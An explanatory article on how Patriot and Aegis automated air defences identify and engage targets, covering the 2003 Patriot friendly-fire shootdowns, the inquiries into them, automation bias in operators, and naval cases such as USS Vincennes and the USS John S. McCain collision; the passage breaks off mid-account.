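# How test findings on automated weapons reach the crews who operate them, and what happens when they do not

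## How automated air defences work, and how they are tested

An automated air defence system uses radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, identify which are threats, and guide interceptors to them, while people direct or oversee the process. Navies use these systems on warships and armies use them on land. Automation is hard to avoid because a crew working by hand could not keep up with fast missiles or large attacks. But the computer can misidentify an object, and the crew may then mistakenly fire on its own or allied forces, which is called fratricide or friendly fire.

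Armed forces test these weapons before they enter service and again after major upgrades, and the tests often reveal faults that crews must know about to use the weapons safely. Safety then depends largely on whether the crews learn of these faults and change how they operate the weapons. The best documented case is the US Army's Patriot, which entered service in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

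### One engagement, step by step

*Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual written before the ballistic-missile upgrades, describes the engagement sequence in detail. A Patriot battery then had one radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station. The station, a truck-mounted shelter, was the only part of the battery staffed during an air battle. Two operators sat at its consoles. One started and monitored engagements, and the other made sure the battery did not engage friendly aircraft. A similar station at battalion level coordinated up to six batteries.

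The radar first searches an assigned sector, steering its beam electronically while its flat antenna stays still. Once the radar can follow an object steadily, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned label. The battery passes the track to the battalion, where another computer compares it with tracks from other radars, so that one aircraft does not appear as several.

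The next steps are classification and identification. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification determines whether the object is friendly, hostile or unknown. An Army handbook of October 2000, *FM 44-100-2*, lists the two as separate functions of the Patriot radar. But a mistake in classification can decide the identification, because if the computer classifies a friendly jet as an incoming ballistic missile, hardly anyone will check whether it is friendly.

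In the 1987 design, identification worked by points. During set-up the crew or the battalion entered criteria such as safe-passage corridors, prohibited zones and a minimum safe speed. A track that met a friendly criterion gained points and a track that broke a rule lost them. Every few seconds the computer added up the total:

score = points for friendly indications − points for hostile indications

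The software labelled a track a friend or assumed friend if its score was high enough, hostile if it was low enough, and otherwise left it unknown. It held three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising alert and war, so the same flight could get a different label depending on which set was in use. A friendly pilot who strayed into a prohibited zone lost points just as an enemy would.

The strongest single piece of evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, immediately made the track a "true friend" and overrode any other label, including one that an operator had assigned by hand. Replies in the unencrypted modes count for less because an enemy could imitate them. *FM 44-46*, which covers shoulder-fired missiles, tells the gunner to treat a Mode 4 reply as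 a positive friend, a Mode 3 reply as a possible friend, and an aircraft that gives neither as unknown. The challenge cannot show that an aircraft is hostile, because one that does not reply may belong to the enemy or may be a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong codes.

A label does not yet make a target. Commanders set a weapons control status for each area. Under "weapons free" the computer may automatically engage hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none. For the tracks that remain eligible, the computer works out how urgent each one is:

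time to last launch = target's time to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time

If a jet is 60 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 35 seconds to meet it, the battery has 25 seconds to fire. The computer ranks the threats in a queue and re-evaluates it once a second.

The two operating modes differ from this point on. In semi-automatic mode the queue is a recommendation, and nothing launches until an operator picks a track and presses the engage switch. In automatic mode the computer works through the queue and fires when each launch is due, unless a person stops it. According to the manual, the only pause crews were guaranteed was the "operator override time", which a target had to spend on the displayed queue before an automatic launch. Units could set this time from 0 to 30 seconds, and a setting of zero removed the guaranteed pause.

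In both modes the computer then chose a launcher and sent a final IFF challenge. A valid Mode 4 reply cancelled the engagement, and a reply in one of the weaker IFF modes put it on hold. If the IFF equipment was out of service, the computer skipped the check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) lists aborting a missile in flight as an option in the Patriot decision cycle. In the 1987 design, switching off the radar's transmissions destroyed any missile in the air, but the battery also lost every track it held.

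Identification and engagement had separate switches, and the U.S. Army manual recommended leaving identification on automatic because the computer assigned labels faster and more consistently than people did. A crew in semi-automatic mode would therefore usually be authorising shots based on the computer's labels. The crew's decision is an independent check only if they have other information, such as a radio report or a flight plan, and time to use it.

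The time crews have to act varies widely. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough figures of 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the missile, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. Those figures suit an incoming missile that is in the air for several minutes. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

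### Where the automatic mode came from

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thought its semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, the missile system that preceded Patriot. Automatic mode was so different that he asked one of the contractor's engineers where its logic came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Hawley bases this account on that one conversation, though the engineer was in a position to know.

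Safeguard was meant to protect the bases of America's nuclear missiles, according to *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD System* of the Bell Laboratories project history. Its two interceptors, Sprint and Spartan, carried nuclear warheads. Treaty limits and decisions in Washington reduced a plan for up to twelve sites to a single complex in North Dakota and a command centre in Colorado. The complex began routine operation on 28 September 1975, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, and operated only briefly. Nearly all of the defence was automated. According to *Chapter 11. Data Processing System* of the Bell Laboratories history, computers identified and tracked the threat, chose where to intercept it, and generated the orders to launch and guide the missiles. People authorised the use of the nuclear weapons, monitored the automatic operation and could take manual control if necessary.

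That division of labour suited the job. An object falling from space towards a missile field during a nuclear war was almost certainly an enemy warhead, because no friendly aircraft flew at those heights. Wasting an interceptor also mattered far less than losing a base. Patriot works lower down, in air that it shares with friendly fighters and transports, where a wrong classification or identification is much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators must handle those, if they have the time and expertise. Automatic mode was close to all or nothing, so it also gave them few chances to step in.

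Sources differ on whether the Army told Patriot crews to use automatic mode. Hawley recalls that when Patriot first reached units, official guidance was not to use it, and that his own early studies supported this for aircraft. The U.S. Army manual of February 1987, however, calls automatic the preferred engagement mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The guidance may have changed between 1984 and 1987, or different parts of the Army may have held different views; Hawley mentions a school of thought that favoured automatic. For the guidance in 1987, the manual is better evidence than Hawley's recollection.

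Engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take each step, and Patriot crews fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode in 1991. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against large missile attacks, but he objects to trusting it as much when there are many aircraft in the sky.

### The operator as supervisor

The crew of an automated system exercises supervisory control, which means it monitors an automated process and steps in when the process goes wrong. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies this idea to air defence. It reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which the computer does nothing at the first step and acts regardless of the operator at the tenth. Patriot's two modes fit steps five and six. In semi-automatic mode, at step five, the computer carries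 out its suggestion only if the operator approves. In automatic mode, at step six, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, so hesitating permits a shot that it would have prevented in semi-automatic mode.

One of three well-known difficulties with supervisory control is staying vigilant. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display where little happens, and an air defence crew may wait for days. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how anyone could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

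Operators who do not handle each track themselves also tend to lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and being able to project what will happen next. They notice abnormal events later and take longer to act, and in air defence the engagement may be over before they understand what is happening.

The last difficulty, loss of skill, builds up over months and years. People who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, a problem familiar among airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Regular simulator sessions are the usual remedy, but nobody can program a simulator with an undiscovered fault. Automation therefore often increases the need for training. The operator has to understand both the air battle and how the computer reaches its conclusions.

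Hawley and colleagues drew these points from research on aviation, industrial plants and laboratory tasks. They argued that the points also apply to air defence, but did not measure Patriot crews. The problems recur across such different kinds of work that they probably occur in air defence too.

Operators can also rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. An operator who believes the system is always right stops making checks and pays less attention to contradictory evidence. A long run of correct results encourages this, and one study that Hawley and colleagues cite found that the more reliable the automation, the more harm it did when it failed. The opposite error is under-reliance, in which operators who have often seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right. In a mass missile attack, a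 crew that insists on checking every track may be overwhelmed.

Calibrated reliance lies between the two. It means relying on a system only as far as its reliability in the present conditions warrants. A crew cannot judge that reliability from the console alone. Hawley and colleagues cite John Lee and Katrina See, who argue that training should cover how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and which situations trigger them. For a weapon that crews seldom fire in combat, most of that information has to come from tests.

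### Who runs the tests, and what each party produces

Military testing has two main stages. Developmental tests check whether the equipment meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions with engineers nearby. Operational tests come later, when ordinary service members use the system in realistic conditions. A limited user test is a smaller operational test, often of an upgrade. Testing produces data, and evaluation is the separate job of judging what the data mean for troops in the field.

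Human-systems integration, the work of fitting a system, its users and their training to one another, should be part of both stages. The US Army started its programme for this, MANPRINT, in the mid-1980s, shortly after Patriot entered service. Its specialists examine displays, controls, staffing, training and safety. They gather evidence by watching crews perform and by using questionnaires and interviews. Hawley pointed out in 2007 that questionnaires are limited because operators new to a system may not know what they are missing.

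There are six parties between a test and a crew. The names below are the ones the US Army used during the Patriot tests of the 2000s.

| Party | Its part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the prime contractor) | Designs and builds the system | Hardware, software upgrades and technical fixes |
| Programme office (the "materiel developer") | Manages contract, money and schedule; oversees developmental testing | Specifications, developmental test results, requests to release equipment to units |
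| Independent evaluator (Army Test and Evaluation Command, with its Army Evaluation Center) | Runs operational tests and judges the results | Test reports and a system assessment report |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in the Pentagon | Approves operational test plans for major programmes and oversees the tests | Reports on single systems and an annual report, for the Secretary of Defense and Congress |
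| Training command (Training and Doctrine Command) | Says what the Army needs from a system; runs the schools | Requirements, manuals, courses and training standards |
| Unit | Supplies soldiers for tests; operates the system | Local standing procedures, drills and certified crews |

Congress created the Director's office in 1983 so that someone outside the services would review their operational tests. Neither the Director nor the Army's own evaluator runs the programmes they judge. They can report a fault, but others are responsible for fixing it.

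Post-Deployment Build 6, a Patriot software upgrade, is an example of how this testing works. From the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, a Patriot unit trained for a limited user test of the upgrade, first on the new equipment and then as a complete unit. Its soldiers operated the upgraded system in the test while Army Research Laboratory staff assessed human performance. The Army Evaluation Center wrote its assessment. There was also a request for a conditional materiel release, which is formal permission to issue equipment to units before all conditions are met.

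The type of test finding determines who has to act on it. A materiel finding concerns hardware or software, and the programme office must respond to it. If the computer mislabels a certain kind of track, for instance, the programme office can pay the contractor to change the code. A non-materiel finding concerns training, doctrine, procedures or staffing, which are mainly the responsibility of the training command and the units. One fault can produce both kinds of finding. Until the new code arrives, crews need to know which tracks the computer gets wrong and what to check before they fire, so that information has to go into a course, a manual or the unit's written procedures.

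## Inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crews that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 fired after their computers reported incoming missiles. In the same campaign, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar that its pilot took for an Iraqi one. The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a board of inquiry into the loss of its Tornado, and a US Army board examined both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. In 2004, Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the human role in the errors. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, released short summaries of the American findings.

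### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet when the missile hit, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board's findings. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

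The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot had no general air defence role in this war, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A symbol on the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew fired, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its own base met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

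A Mode 4 reply would still have prevented the engagement. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them.

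The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The missing links may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that re-examined the accident, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery depended on Mode 4 alone for identification. The RAF board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power, it probably could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and the missing data link would then have mattered more than the missing codes.

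Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had disputed the Army's claims about Patriot in the 1991 war, rejected the official account. According to an AFP report in Dawn (2004), he used the appendix to the American investigation to argue that the crew had fired at a "ghost", a false track caused by interference from other Patriot radars. He argued that the track was heading for a troop encampment about 15 kilometres north of the battery. The computer had put it in threat category 9, too low to mark it for engagement, whereas a missile aimed at the battery would have been in category 1. In his account, the interceptor found no missile and homed in on the Tornado instead.

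Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, sets out how a ghost could arise. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a similar radar is tracking the same aircraft in the same mode, the first radar may pick up the other's echo and time it as its own:

range error = (c × dt + dR) ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, dt is the time between the two radars' pulses, and dR is the difference in their distances from the aircraft. If both radars are equally far away and their pulses are 10 microseconds apart, the ghost appears 1.5 kilometres from the aircraft. If that interval drifts, the ghost moves regardless of what the aircraft is doing.

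Postol calls this a guess. The RAF board had better evidence for the Tornado: the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. It concluded that the Tornado's own flight profile had met the missile criteria. However, its published summary does not address the threat category that Postol found in the American appendix.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley recalls that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

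On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery nearer the front detected the missile too, and decided that the battery and the troops it was defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

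The fullest account of the next few seconds comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, relied on unnamed Army sources, who told him that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the position of the forward battery, Echo. An officer at the command centre then ordered Echo to bring up its launchers.

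According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement was supposed to add a human decision before launch, but it gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

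Central Command gave a different account, according to the Post, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the official summary did not explain how. Hawley's account is more specific, and he had discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but he is the only source for what the director intended.

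It is also unclear what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and Hawley described it the same way in 2007. By 2017 he attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. In that account, the track matched no real object, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Narrower classification rules might stop a computer from classifying an aircraft as a missile, but they would do less about a track caused by interference. Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

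Riggs's sources also described a near miss. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 changed on Alpha Battery's screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Despite orders to launch, Alpha's officers held fire while they checked the flight data to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Alpha was farther back and had more time than Echo, which had launched its missiles before anyone could make that check.

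The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. If the sources were right, the crew acted differently because it had experienced the fault. This does not show that the crew had learned to tell false tracks from real ones, and ignoring every track would have been disastrous in a real attack.

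After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. No Patriot battery fired again during the campaign.

### The F-16

A day or two after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and destroyed the radar dish, but nobody was hurt, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003). He had assumed the radar was Iraqi. Riggs was with the battery, and The Register (2004) quotes him as saying everyone there thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

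According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the radar misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the console to overrule the computer. The pilot also mistook the Patriot's radar signal for an enemy's, because he too had only moments to decide.

### What each inquiry blamed

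The four bodies had different evidence and responsibilities. The US Army board's reports are secret, so its entry below is based on what Hawley quoted and recalled.

| Body | Evidence | What it blamed | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado only) | Wreckage, data recorder, British and American witnesses | Eight unranked factors: missile criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, aircraft routing, and misleading instructions to aircrew | Research into IFF failures; closer coordination of airspace planning and operations |
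| US Army board | Secret | Crews trained in "rote drills"; the tactical director's failure to stop the F/A-18 engagement | More expert crews; a reprimand for the tactical director |
| Defense Science Board | Briefings from the services, contractors and analysts | Poor Mode 4 performance; weak sharing of the air picture; largely automatic operation | A Mode 4 fix; better shared information; more operator control |
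| Army Research Laboratory | Board documents, interviews, observation of Patriot training | Automation that neglected the operator; unwarranted trust; shallow training; inexperienced crews | New operator roles and command arrangements; more expert crews |

Each body's remedies depended partly on what it could influence. The RAF could change its own aircraft and procedures, and the officer who reviewed the board's work asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. But the RAF could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on American changes to Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005) looked beyond the individual crews and concluded that the links needed to combine information from Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and warships did not yet exist, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

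All four inquiries criticised how the Army had trained crews to use a highly automated weapon. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the British and American investigators shared information, the laboratory read the Army board's documents, and the Defense Science Board received briefings on the Army and Air Force investigations.

Investigators also disagreed about the Tornado's IFF. AFP reported that the American inquiry blamed an incorrect setting "in major part". The RAF board concluded that the equipment had a fault and that the navigator had not switched it off, deliberately or by accident. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's announcement also referred to a transponder failure. The RAF board's explanation fits the evidence better, since the board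 had examined both the equipment's possible failures and the crew's actions.

### Time, training and blame

The RAF board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, which conflicts with Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds. Ten seconds is barely enough to read the display, but a minute might be enough to radio the neighbouring battery and ask about friendly aircraft.

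The figures may cover different periods. The minute might begin when the track appeared and the ten seconds when it became ready to engage, but neither source defines its starting point. The board's estimate deserves more weight because it came from a detailed reconstruction of this accident. Hawley mentioned his figure in passing, as an example of how little time ballistic missiles allow, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

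The two countries' boards also described the training differently. The RAF board called the crew "fully trained", whereas the Army board considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both can be right, because the crew could have completed all the required training even though the requirements were too low. The RAF board itself noted that the training covered generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

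The Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) acknowledged that training problems might have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. Fifteen months later, the Army's public statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), described the soldiers' training as extensive and highly realistic. It listed improvements to equipment, software and procedures but did not mention any shortcomings in training.

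The sharpest dispute concerned the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, the Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. The board believed there was enough evidence at the time to stop it. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

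Alpha Battery's restraint gives the board's case some support, because it suggests that flight data could expose such a mistake. But Alpha had more time than the director, who would have had only seconds to doubt a track that two batteries and his own command centre had reported as a missile. The board's case therefore depends on what his screen showed after launch, which is not public. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand was apparently never issued. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished.

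### The laboratory's causal chain

Vane wanted the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to reconstruct them again. Hawley set out the laboratory's answer, a chain of causes that began with Patriot's design.

Its starting point was "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without enough thought for how people will perform afterwards. Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to which tasks the computer left to operators, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. They also neglected how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

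Weaknesses in how Patriot classified tracks made this more dangerous. Operational tests had exposed them, but neither software upgrades nor crew training had fully dealt with them. What the Army's own board called a "blind faith in technology" added to the danger. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 strengthened that faith, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

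Crews practised set routines and were evaluated on the same ones, so good results convinced crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Hawley argues that these conditions had produced automation bias by the start of the war.

The chain explains why a crew might fire on a false report without questioning it, but it explains less about why these two aircraft were lost. It leaves out the Tornado's silent IFF and the battery's missing communications equipment. In the F/A-18 case, a misunderstanding about automatic mode mattered as well as trust in the track. The laboratory also worked backwards from two accidents and did not compare the crews involved with those that avoided mistakes. Vane had already complained of poor vigilance and "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the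 work, so the laboratory began with much of its eventual diagnosis.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, places the main cause earlier still, in how the Pentagon bought software. Contractors settled the design first, and soldiers tried it near the end, when basic changes were no longer practical. This helps explain why so much was left to operators, but it does not independently confirm the laboratory's argument, because Ding relies heavily on Hawley's papers and an interview with him.

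### How rare the errors were

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews shot down two of them. They also engaged nine real ballistic missiles. The same two errors look very different depending on the comparison:

errors per friendly sortie = 2 ÷ 41,000, or about 1 in 20,500

share of engagements that were fratricides = 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or about 18%

Both figures are correct. A Patriot crew was very unlikely to shoot down any particular friendly aircraft, but friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements. With only nine missiles, keeping fratricides to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than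 the actual rate.

To judge an alarm, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire, as well as how reliable the system is in general. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 war.

The rate per sortie is only a rough guide. One flight could pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries, each of which might track it many times, while another might never come near one. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, which would make the error rate per observation far lower. But Patriot could fire without Air Force approval for only about the first half of the 30-day campaign, so counting every sortie understates the risk during that period. The rate is also based on only two events.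 If they were independent, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700.

The F/A-18 may not belong in this calculation. If the Patriot crew that shot it down was firing at a false track, the share of false tracks that led to a launch is a more useful figure. Riggs reports that hundreds of false tracks appeared during the war. One or two launches among several hundred false tracks would be a rate below 1%, but still far higher than 1 in 20,500.

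Even the 18% depends on which incidents are counted. Ding includes the F-16 and gets three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. That is a reasonable way to count friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, but Patriot did not fire in the F-16 case, so 2 of 11, or 18%, is a better measure of how often crews fired at the wrong target.

### What secrecy and hindsight hide

The inquiries established physical facts and the order of events much more firmly than how far each factor contributed. They found that the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked Mode 1 codes and that its communications equipment had not arrived. The RAF board could say with confidence that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado, but nobody can be as sure that better training would have. Crews trained in the same way also engaged nine real missiles, and the habit of firing quickly may have helped them.

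Hindsight affects the critics as well as the Army board. Hawley, who had warned about automatic mode since the early 1990s, called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". His warnings were sound, but two errors in 41,000 sorties do not show that these particular accidents were bound to happen.

Secrecy makes the competing explanations harder to check. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the public version says that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and its summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile, which was what other Patriot crews most needed to know.

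The public evidence does not settle whether crews knew about the classification problem before the war. Hawley wrote that users either were not informed of it or did little in response. Riggs's reporting is clearer about false tracks. Echo's battalion had seen them for weeks before the invasion, and once an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers knew that the radar could show missiles that did not exist, but they had no dependable way to tell those from real ones, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

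## Inquiries into warship accidents and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

Navies have had similar trouble with automated air defence, and some of their investigators had better records than the Patriot boards did. The US Navy's main system is Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers and missile launchers on cruisers and destroyers. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty, sit at consoles in the ship's combat information center and report what they see to the captain. Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. A destroyer's crew had a different problem with automation in 2017, when they lost track of which console was steering the ship.

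### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered them to fire two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft 9 miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes (*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* (Iran Chamber Society) and *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* (Los Angeles Times) describe how much the testimony differed from the tapes.

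| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending, possibly to attack |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | The speed of a fighter |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, with the same code throughout | Mode 2, with a code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The crew's account also shaped what the public first heard. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal air corridor. All three claims were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, had tracked the same aircraft, and its crew judged it non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired.

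Aegis had therefore measured the flight correctly. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But most of what Rogers knew came from people reading figures aloud from their consoles.

The display made those figures easy to get wrong. The large screens in front of the captain showed each track as a symbol on a map, without its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at a console, and nothing showed whether it was rising or falling. To work that out during a gun battle, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the new one. One misread or misremembered number could make a climbing aircraft seem to be descending. When Crowe endorsed the report, he recommended improving the displays, including how they presented altitude.

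The IFF error probably had a similar cause. To challenge an aircraft, the operator placed a marker over it and read the replies from that spot, but the marker did not follow the aircraft. Fogarty attributed the error to the operator leaving the marker over Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, so the Mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground while the airliner flew on.

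Stress helped such errors persist. Fogarty wrote that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The crew expected an attack, and each wrong report fitted that expectation. Crowe said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

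The Patriot crews of 2003 showed automation bias when they accepted a computer's wrong answer. The Vincennes crew made nearly the opposite mistake by failing to take in a correct one. A test that measured how often tired, frightened operators misread altitude might have helped them. A warning about radar faults would not have, because the radar had none that mattered. The Navy later paid for a research programme on decisions under stress.

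### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. Although the ship was not in combat, the case is relevant because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates American transport accidents, examined what the crew knew about an automated control system.

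The crew controlled steering and thrust through touchscreens at several stations on the ship's bridge, including the helm, which normally steered, and the lee helm beside it, which could control the engines. A sailor could transfer control of steering or thrust from one station to another. This let the crew divide the work as they liked, but a station with working screens might not be controlling anything. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* explains that a sailor could also transfer control by accident.

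The system had a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering, but the McCain was in "backup manual" mode, which removed the safeguard, according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*. In this mode one station could take the steering without any action at the other. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB calling this an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

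The ship was travelling at 18 knots in heavy traffic when the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed. He ordered the crew to transfer thrust control to the lee helm, but a watchstander accidentally transferred steering control too. The helmsman's controls had no effect, so he reported that he had lost steering. The steering worked throughout, but control of it had moved to the station beside him.

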